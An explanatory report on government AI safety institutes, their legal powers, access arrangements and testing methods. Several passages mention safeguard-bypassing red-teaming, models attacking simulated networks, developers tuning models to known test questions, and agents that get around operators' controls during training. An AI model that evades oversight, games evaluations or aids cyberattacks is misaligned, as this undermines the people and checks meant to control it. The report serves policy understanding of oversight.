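# AI Safety Institutes: their mandates, their role in evaluating models, and their relation to private auditors

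## What AI safety institutes are, and how an evaluation differs from an audit

An AI safety institute is a government body with technical staff that tests advanced AI models and develops better methods for testing them. The UK and the US set up the first two around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists seven jurisdictions that had an institute or something close to one by that autumn. The other four were the EU, Singapore, Canada and France.

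The British institute grew out of a smaller project, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into a permanent institute soon after. The Prime Minister announced the institute on 26 October, a week before the summit, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. The institute launched on the summit's second day, when national leaders and AI companies also agreed to work together on safety testing. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute as Britain's contribution to that agreement.

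The three early institutes differed a good deal in size and ambition. The US one had $10 million and about a dozen staff in 2024, while the British one had dozens of researchers. Japan's planned to rely on tests built by its partners and do no research and development of its own. Still, Araujo and colleagues found enough in common to treat them as one model. Each employed technical specialists and sat inside government. The British institute was in the science and technology ministry, the American one in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, and the Japanese one in an agency of the economy ministry. Each dealt only with the safety of advanced models, and none had regulatory power.

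Araujo and colleagues argue that the institutes' lack of regulatory power was partly an advantage, because such power brings procedure and political trouble, and the institutes gained from being small and quick. They think government status probably helps the institutes negotiate access, since a company that turns down a voluntary arrangement may face a compulsory one later. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator", will not designate any system as "safe", and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

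The EU AI Office, created in early 2024, does some of the same testing as the safety institutes, but it also supervises AI companies under the EU's AI Act. It can request information from them and apply sanctions (Variengien and Martinet, *AI Safety Institutes*, 2024).

The British and American institutes have since been renamed. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and is now part of the Cabinet Office; "UK AISI" fits both names. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce announced, in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. By October 2026 it had become NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name follows the federal government's wider switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super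 intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, though some experts consider the term more of an aspiration than a description. This report uses "CAISI" for the American institute at every date.

### Evaluation, audit and the words around them

People who write about AI often use "evaluation" and "audit" for the same work. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as a kind of structured evaluation, and much of what it discusses under that name is model testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the terms more sharply. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, and verification as confirming that one specific claim is true.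 It defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, meant to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

Older industries also have a vocabulary for this. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from the two main international standards bodies, adds that someone must set the requirements before an audit begins, a condition that matters a lot for AI. An audit must then conclude how far the company meets those requirements, whereas an evaluation can end with a number without anyone deciding whether it is good.

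Red-teaming is a form of evaluation in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system do something harmful. Certification, as ISO/IEC uses the term, is an independent body's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets the requirements. Accreditation is a similar statement that an auditor or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. Neither is a legal guarantee. Regulation differs from both because a public authority sets binding rules and can punish a company that breaks them.

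Four questions separate these activities better than the definitions do.

| | Who sets the criterion? | Who checks? | Who may see the result? | Who can act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The evaluator, who chooses what to measure; often there is no pass mark | The developer, an institute or a private firm | The developer, and others as far as their agreement allows | Mainly the developer |
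| Red-teaming | The tester, who picks a harmful outcome and tries to bring it about | The same bodies | The developer first, since details of a working attack would help attackers | Mainly the developer, by repairing the weakness |
| Audit | The writers of a law, a standard or a company policy, before the work starts | An independent auditor | The company's board in full; outsiders often in summary | The board, customers, insurers or a regulator |
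| Certification | The owner of the certification scheme | An independent certifier | Anyone who relies on the certificate | The certifier, which can suspend or withdraw it |
| Accreditation | The body that writes the standard for auditors | An accreditation body | Anyone choosing an auditor | The accreditation body, by withdrawing recognition |
| Regulation | A legislature or regulator | The regulator, or a body that the law names | The regulator, and the public where the law provides for it | The regulator, through orders and penalties |

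In the last column, an institute that only evaluates depends heavily on the developer's goodwill. That can be enough. Brundage and colleagues point to pre-release tests in which UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that the developers dealt with before releasing the models. But those developers were willing to make the repairs, so we can learn little from these cases about what would happen if a company disputed a finding that threatened an important launch.

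### First, second and third parties

Assessments fall into three types, depending on who carries them out. A first-party assessment is one that an organisation makes of itself. ISO/IEC extends this to outside consultants who act on the organisation's behalf and under its control, so hiring an outside firm doesn't by itself make the assessment independent. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser inspecting a supplier. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

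Government institutes are hard to classify as second or third parties. ISO/IEC's examples of second parties include central procurement offices and regulators that protect consumers, so an institute whose government buys AI models in bulk might also be one. Writers on AI usually ignore this and call everyone outside the company a third party. Brundage and colleagues, for example, cite the institutes' testing as evidence of what third-party assessment can achieve. The looser usage is fine for most purposes, but it obscures the possibility that a government has its own interest in a test's result.

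A private auditor, meaning a non-governmental evaluator or auditor independent of the developer, is a third party in the strict sense. It may be a company or a non-profit organisation. The developer may pay it, since ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority and does not mention money. However, an auditor that depends on a client's fees may not be able to stay free of that client's control.

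### How far inside an assessor can look

Casper and colleagues took their terms for access from software testing. With black-box access, an assessor can only put questions to the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including the weights (the numbers set by training), the activations (the values the model computes as it works) and the gradients (which show how a small change in an input or a weight would shift the output). It also lets the assessor fine-tune the model, or train it further. They add a fourth category, outside-the-box access, for information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

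What an assessor can do depends on the level of access. Black-box access is enough to run sets of test questions and attacks that people write by hand. An assessor needs white-box access for attacks that use gradients to search for a weak point, for fine-tuning, and for most attempts to study the mechanism behind an answer. To check how carefully the developer ran its own tests, an assessor needs documents, because access to the weights won't show this.

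Companies can give an assessor white-box access without handing over the model's weights, which they reasonably worry about doing. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement they call de facto white-box access, in which the assessor can run any analysis on the model through a controlled interface but cannot copy it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum any audit needs, because it yields evidence about the specific system under audit and because an auditor can query an AI system repeatedly, which is much harder with a firm's human decision-makers. Casper and colleagues stress what such testing misses. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so testers find failures mainly where they thought to look. A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.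 The two positions are compatible, since the first concerns the minimum for any audit and the second what a rigorous audit requires. Although a harmful answer proves that a problem exists, a clean result is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

Researchers also define these labels differently. Brundage and colleagues class a model's chain-of-thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering, as grey-box information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, allow it under black-box access. Training data counts as white-box for Brundage and colleagues and as outside-the-box for Casper and colleagues. Because "grey-box access" alone is ambiguous, a test report should list what the testers had access to. Charnock and colleagues would also have it state how much the developer told the testers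 about the model and how long the testers had. Their classification is meant to fill a gap in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without spelling out what that means in practice.

The more independent evaluators are, the less access they tend to have. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves white-box access for first parties and possibly second parties. Third parties have often had to work from the outside, but they have still exposed real problems.

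### One claim, checked by everyone

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and claims that it gives no serious help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon.

The claim could be true because the model cannot give useful answers, or because it can give them but safeguards stop them from reaching users. Typical safeguards are training the model to refuse such requests and using classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. An evaluator has to test the two possibilities separately.

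For the first, the evaluator asks for a version of the model without safeguards. CAISI reported in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. The evaluator might give this version laboratory problems written by experts, or compare how far non-experts get on a harmless stand-in task with and without the model. Poor results are good evidence for the developer but not proof, because the testers may have had too little time or worded their questions badly, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that don't show up under ordinary questioning.

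If the stripped-down version is very helpful, the whole claim depends on the safeguards. Red-teamers then attack the version the public will get, and record how often they break through and how much effort it takes.

Governments are better suited than anyone else to run some evaluations. A realistic test of a model's weapons knowledge requires people who know what the dangerous answers are, and some of that knowledge is secret. For this reason, the UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run national security evaluations. CAISI's agreements with developers provide for testing in classified settings. A private evaluator without clearance would have to use substitutes for the most sensitive questions.

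Suppose 3 of 200 serious attacks got past the safeguards. The evaluation can't settle whether that amounts to "no serious help", because somebody has to have written down beforehand what counts as serious. The auditor's job begins at this point. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold a company to its own published safety policies, the applicable regulations and good industry practice. If the developer's policy treats any reliable way around the safeguards as a reason to delay, three successes might be enough for the auditor to reject the claim.

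The auditor would then look at matters that no test of the model can reach.

One question for an auditor is whether the evaluators tested the same model that the company released. In the first test, the two differ on purpose because the evaluators wanted the safeguards off. But developers also keep adjusting models and the software around them, so a finding can become outdated within days or weeks. The auditor would use the company's records to trace the tested version to the released one, and ask what had changed and whether the change could affect the result.

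Another question is whether the safeguards actually run. The classifier the red-teamers faced may be missing from a version for selected customers or from the one the company's own staff use. A thief who copied the weights could also run the model without the classifier. For reasons like these, Brundage and colleagues count internal use and information security as part of an audit. They warn against judging a whole company from a test of one component.

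A company may also soften or withhold a negative finding, and outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether it has. For example, an internal team might find another way through the safeguards, and a manager under pressure to meet the launch date might leave it out of the summary for the board. To check, an auditor would need the original test results, the documents given to the people who approved the release, and interviews with the staff who did the testing. Even then, it would be hard to know that the company had produced everything, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. They propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an auditor verified and how much it took on trust.

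If all of this went well, a certifier could state that the developer's controls on biological risk met a named standard, and an accreditation body could vouch for the certifier's competence. Each could withdraw its own approval, but neither could force the developer to act. Only a regulator with the right legal powers could order the developer to hand over the missing test results, postpone the release or restore a safeguard, and fine it for refusing.

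The early institutes evaluated models but did not audit developers, and they had to negotiate for access. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) explains that the institutes need good relations with the companies to test their models at all, but critics fear that this closeness will make them less impartial. Private auditors who depend on developers for fees and access face a similar problem. It is still undecided whether the institutes should audit developers themselves, support private auditors, or do both.

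## The institutes' mandates and legal powers

An institute can examine a developer only as far as the law or the developer allows. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can make a company hand over a model or hold back a release, and no statute establishes either body. The EU AI Office can demand access, call for changes and have a company fined for refusing. These powers apply mostly after a model is on the market.

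### UK AISI

British ministers created UK AISI as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A directorate is a branch of a department with no legal identity of its own, so a prime minister can move or close it without a vote in Parliament. Andy Burnham moved it in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments, and divides the science department's work among several ministries. The AI Security Institute's website still lists the science department as its parent, in a description that predates the move.

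The institute says its job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests leading models before and after release, advises policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and does or funds research on reducing the risks. Its research covers misuse for cyberattacks and the strength of developers' safeguards. It also covers alignment (whether a system behaves as its makers intended), control (how to oversee a system that doesn't), and whether AI systems could copy themselves or evade human oversight.

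The February 2025 name change altered the institute's priorities but not its powers. According to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), the new name came with a broader mandate covering AI-enabled cyber threats, offensive AI capabilities and hostile uses of AI. That probably overstates the change, since the institute had planned from the start to test whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. In 2025 the government did announce a new team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. The remit therefore expanded to cover more crime and national security work and fewer social harms. Loss of human control over AI systems is still on the institute's list of research areas.

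UK AISI gets access to unreleased models by agreement. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies that have agreed to share models before release. It also says the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. The developer's consent is not always enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had for a time blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing some American models, before UK AISI resumed testing in October 2026.

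The institute has more freedom over what it publishes. It released its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos within a week of getting access, according to CEPA, and it makes many of its testing tools public. Ministers can also ask it to publish. At Burnham's request, it released *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a briefing on the growing risks of AI, on 30 November 2026.

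If UK AISI found a dangerous flaw and the developer chose to release the model anyway, the institute could do little more than warn ministers and perhaps the public. The measures Burnham sets out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also place no obligations on developers. He asks AI companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He wants other countries to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and the institute is to publish proposed international standards for discussion at the G20.

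In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would deal with the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses and ensure that someone can review them properly. The amendments may create legal duties, but the details were still open, including which companies the duties would cover. A power to review incidents would also be different from a power to test models before release.

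### CAISI

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* traces CAISI to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Its parent body, NIST, is a measurement and standards laboratory and does not regulate companies. Biden's order did, however, require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The institute survived, but with even less legal backing than before.

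Its first agreements with developers, in August 2024, were memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. They provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing the risks. The institute also planned to work closely with UK AISI in suggesting safety improvements to the two companies. Such memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could have later withheld its next model.

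In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from the US institute's name. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, he complained that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The institute stayed inside NIST and became what NIST (2025) called industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and research on commercial AI.

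The institute took its latest name in 2026, and under that name NIST gives it six tasks. It helps industry write voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. It compares American systems with those of adversaries and searches the adversaries' systems for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave. It develops tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Finally, it represents the US abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and works for American dominance of international standards.

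The office that tests American companies' models is also the companies' contact in government and their advocate overseas. That combination is appropriate for a body whose job is to help industry and inform the government, but an auditor with the same duties would struggle to convince people that it was impartial.

The evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", for which NIST's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The institute also works on loss of control, which isn't among those examples. In October 2026 ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal government, described ten practices that CAISI had written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. They cover AI agents that act without instruction and get around their operators' controls during training or testing. Under these practices, developers should watch for such behaviour,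 shut it down, confirm that they have contained it before the agents resume work, and notify the government. All ten are voluntary, including the notification.

### What the agreements of May 2026 provide for

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, identifies those partnerships as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Five of the leading American developers therefore had some arrangement with the institute.

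The new agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release and do other research. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards, which gives testers much more access than ordinary customers have. This isn't necessarily white-box access, because a company can remove the safeguards and still let testers see only the model's answers.

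The agreements also support testing in classified settings, although CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's list of its tasks. These are consistent if other agencies lead the classified work. Evaluators from across government may take part, so a company that signs an agreement with CAISI may have its model examined by other agencies too. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, gives regular feedback.

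The stated purpose of the first agreements, in 2024, was research on safety risks and ways to reduce them. The 2026 agreements put national security first and are also meant to inform the government about international competition in AI. When a test reveals a problem, the agreements provide for "voluntary product improvements". The announcement mentions no penalty for a company that declines to make them or doesn't submit a model.

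CAISI needs no agreement to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights. It assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the model's release in June 2026. By August it had stopped publishing such assessments. CAISI has little legal power over the American companies it works with most closely, but it can test some of their Chinese competitors' models at any time.

### Attempts to change CAISI's powers

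Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or approval. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the government access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The government would have 30 days to review the model and could extend that by another 30.

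The developer would then generally have to carry out the reviewers' recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This comes close to a power to stop a release, but the bill assigns the review to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than to CAISI. The Commerce Department would write the rules.

A more modest proposal would establish CAISI in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved such a bill, from the Republican Jay Obernolte, in June. In November House Republicans still hoped to pass a bill from that summer, of which Obernolte is also an author, before a Democratic majority takes over on 3 January 2027. That bill would establish the centre under the Commerce Department to develop and test rules for the safe use of AI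 and to monitor the industry, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). A statute would make the institute harder to abolish, but it wouldn't give the institute authority over companies unless Congress included that too.

It has become less clear who runs CAISI. It formally belongs to NIST, whose head is also CAISI's acting director. But CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to manage CAISI with him, and that three of its senior staff would move to the White House and report to those two officials. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials gave a similar account in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) and described the arrangement as informal.

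The same article quotes Logan Koepke, of the civil rights and technology group Upturn, who finds the mission of government evaluators unclear if the largest companies are also encouraged to test themselves or hire outsiders. CAISI's six tasks don't settle this. They allow agreements with private evaluators as well as developers, but don't make the institute responsible for checking a private evaluator's work.

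### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission created it by a decision in January 2024, but its legal power over companies comes from the AI Act, an EU law that binds them directly in every member state. The Act gives these powers to the Commission, which exercises most of them through the Office.

These powers concern general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately attacking them. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against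 theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

If the Office doubts a developer's claim that its model gives no serious help with biological weapons, the Commission can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act, such as the developer's own test results. If the documents don't settle whether the company is complying, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular when the Act's scientific panel of independent experts has raised a formal alert.

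To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through an API, the interface other software uses to send questions to the model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fine for refusing. The Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. Article 92 doesn't mention a model's weights. Its wording looks broad enough to cover white-box access, but a company could well dispute that, and the answer would greatly affect how thorough an evaluation could be.

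The Commission may appoint independent experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, to do the evaluation on its behalf. They must have the right expertise and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A private evaluator could therefore work for the regulator instead of the company being evaluated. However, an evaluator that earns most of its income from developers might not qualify as independent, and many of the most experienced evaluators regularly work with developers.

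After an evaluation, Article 93 lets the Commission request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for ignoring such a request, breaking its duties, giving misleading information or refusing access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to €600 million.

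These powers fall short of licensing, because a developer doesn't need the Office's approval to release a model. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and at that stage the voluntary institutes have an advantage. When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, UK AISI was the only non-American body it allowed to assess the model's safety, according to CEPA. The EU's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, but they might not have helped much with a model that wasn't being sold in Europe.

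The Act also gives the public less information than it gives the regulator. It doesn't require the Office to publish its evaluation results, and Article 78 obliges officials to protect trade secrets and source code.

By the start of December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge them. Fines were unlikely to come quickly, because the Commission must first send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The threat of a fine may already make companies more cooperative in private, but outsiders would find that hard to observe.

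### Other countries

Most other governments have followed Britain and the United States in setting up institutes without powers of their own. The table lists these institutes alongside the three main bodies. For the eight other countries, it gives each institute's original mandate or the one its government announced for it.

| Body | Where it sits | Tests models itself? | Writes standards or guidance? | Legal powers over developers? |
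|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office | Yes | Publishes test methods; will propose international standards | None |
| CAISI (US) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Yes | Yes, voluntary ones | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Yes, or through appointed experts | Yes, guidelines and codes of practice | Yes: documents, access, restrictions and fines, through the Commission |
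| Japan | An agency of the economy ministry | Mainly in joint tests | Yes, guides to evaluation and red-teaming | None |
| Singapore | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | Yes | Contributes to government guidance | None |
| South Korea | A state research institute for electronics and telecommunications | Yes | Yes, evaluation criteria | None; the science ministry enforces the AI law |
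| Canada | The innovation ministry, working with research bodies | Mainly research and joint tests | Contributes to guidance | None |
| France | A network of existing state bodies | Yes, through its members | Yes, through its members | None |
| India | A network of universities and other partners under the IT ministry | Mainly through its partners' research | Contributes to guidance | None |
| Australia | The industry department | Yes | Advises the regulators | None; existing regulators enforce the law |
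| China | An association of universities, laboratories and policy institutes | Yes, through its members | Through its members; state bodies issue the standards | None; the internet regulator has them |

Unlike UK AISI and CAISI, South Korea's institute is provided for by name in legislation, the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026. But the Act leaves enforcement to the science ministry, which can investigate companies and order corrections. The largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer.

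China separates the two functions even more clearly. Its nearest counterpart to a safety institute is the AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in 2025 and can serve as a point of contact for foreign institutes. The legal powers belong to the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. China has a stronger check on public launches than Britain or the US, though that check grew out of the state's control of information as much as concern for safety.

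France and India have also built networks out of existing organisations instead of hiring large new teams. This is cheap and quick, and it brings in specialists whom a new office would struggle to recruit. But developers may not know whom to deal with, and one body will find it harder to take responsibility for a difficult finding.

### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with UK AISI as coordinator. The new name suits the network, since several members are not safety institutes or no longer use that name. According to CEPA, Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have established institutes since the network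 began, though this doesn't automatically make them members.

The network has no legal powers and cannot give one member access to a model that another is testing. It can, however, check whether institutes in different countries get the same answer when they run the same test. In the first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They looked at its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made up facts instead of relying on a text it was given. Small differences in method affected the results. This is important for turning evaluations into audits, because a pass mark means little if two competent testers can disagree about whether the same model meets it.

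A second exercise, led by Singapore, tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. The safeguards were often somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The members also compared human grades of the answers with grades from AI models, and found enough disagreement to recommend that people keep checking the AI grades.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps rather than only answering questions. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Agents are harder to test because they can make a serious mistake along the way and still reach the correct result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for a task as simple as booking a flight.

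The choice of models limits what the joint exercises can achieve. Llama 3.1 was available to anyone, so the institutes didn't have to negotiate access. To repeat the exercise on an unreleased frontier model, each institute would need permission from the developer, and for American models perhaps from the US government too.

Common methods could eventually become common standards, which would spare companies from having to satisfy different tests in every country. CEPA warns that competing national standards could leave developers with overlapping and confusing requirements. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set standards for the whole world. The members' mandates are part of the difficulty, because Britain wants its institute to propose standards that other countries can adopt, while CAISI has instructions to ensure that American standards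 prevail.

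## How an institute tests a model, and what its tests have found

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which UK AISI published in October 2024, describes how the institute tests a model. The institute has since made its tests much harder, but later accounts of its work fit the same outline.

### From access to publication

UK AISI can't test every model, so it looks for those likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It has to guess which models will do so before it sees them, partly from the computing power used to train them. It admits that this approach could miss other models that pose a risk.

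The institute then agrees with the developer on what access the testers will get. UK AISI wants two versions of the model: the one the public will use, and a "helpful-only" version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch other safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model, see the developer's own test results and talk to the engineers. In return, it protects the developer's secrets, using a code name for each company and each pre-release test. It may also ask the developer not to log the testers' questions, because a developer that knew the questions could prepare its next model to answer them.

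Lack of access can stop an institute from testing a model. In September 2026 the institute said that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

Testers next decide which dangers to look for. In 2024 the institute tested whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, whether they could manipulate users, whether agents could act in ways that limit human oversight, and how well safeguards held up. For each danger, specialists work out how the harm could happen and which steps a model might make easier. If they are worried about an inexperienced attacker, for example, they should word the test questions as an inexperienced person would. If testers substitute a harmless task for a dangerous step, they need evidence that success on the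 harmless task predicts success on the dangerous step.

Much of the work happens before the model arrives. Staff write the tasks, decide how to score them and draft the report, and senior researchers and outside advisers review the plan. This practice, which scientists call preregistration, saves time when a release is close and makes it harder for testers to choose afterwards whichever finding looks most striking.

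An institute starts with automated tests, in which the model answers questions and attempts short tasks. A second AI model marks the answers using a scheme that experts wrote, and the institute compares those marks with human experts' marks. This stage takes one to two weeks, including checks and the report. If the model does noticeably better than its predecessors in a dangerous area, staff spend another week or two adapting prompts and tools to it and looking for new ways around its safeguards. If the jump in ability is large, experts red-team the model for several weeks, and researchers sometimes run an uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search.

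UK AISI calls these three stages an ideal, and in 2024 it didn't know how reliably the quick tests predicted the results of the slower ones. This gap is serious because nobody would run the slower tests on a model wrongly cleared in the first stage.

Red-teamers may work through a fixed scenario or pursue an open-ended goal, such as making a lot of money. In 2026 the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model despite its safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Agent evaluations are longer automated tests in which the model is given software tools.

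Testers also give some of the tasks to people, either experts or novices depending on the danger, because a model's score means little on its own. People are harder to beat when they have internet access, plenty of time and a reward for doing well. In December 2025 UK AISI reported that models did better than PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions and on laboratory troubleshooting. Models had also begun to complete cyber tasks that typically require at least ten years' experience.

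The institute sends its findings to the developer and to government. Burnham, for instance, saw the results of a test of two OpenAI models before the institute published them in December 2026, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. In 2024 UK AISI was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might affect national security.

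The public sees much less. In January 2026, Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed published evaluations, of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the institute had tested 22 models. That count slightly understates what was public, since UK AISI had also described its tests of three other Claude models in November 2025. It published several more evaluations during 2026, mostly about cyberattacks.

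Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out Trump's new executive order. CAISI kept testing models, but only officials and perhaps the developers would see the results. A joint assessment still appeared on the British institute's website in July, and it found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

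### Attacks on simulated networks

The institute's simpler cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026.

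These challenges test skills one at a time, whereas a real attacker must combine dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. A full attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

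Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference. The newer Mythos also completed a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before, so this result is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

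No one defended either range, and the tests did not penalize the models for setting off alarms. In April, UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

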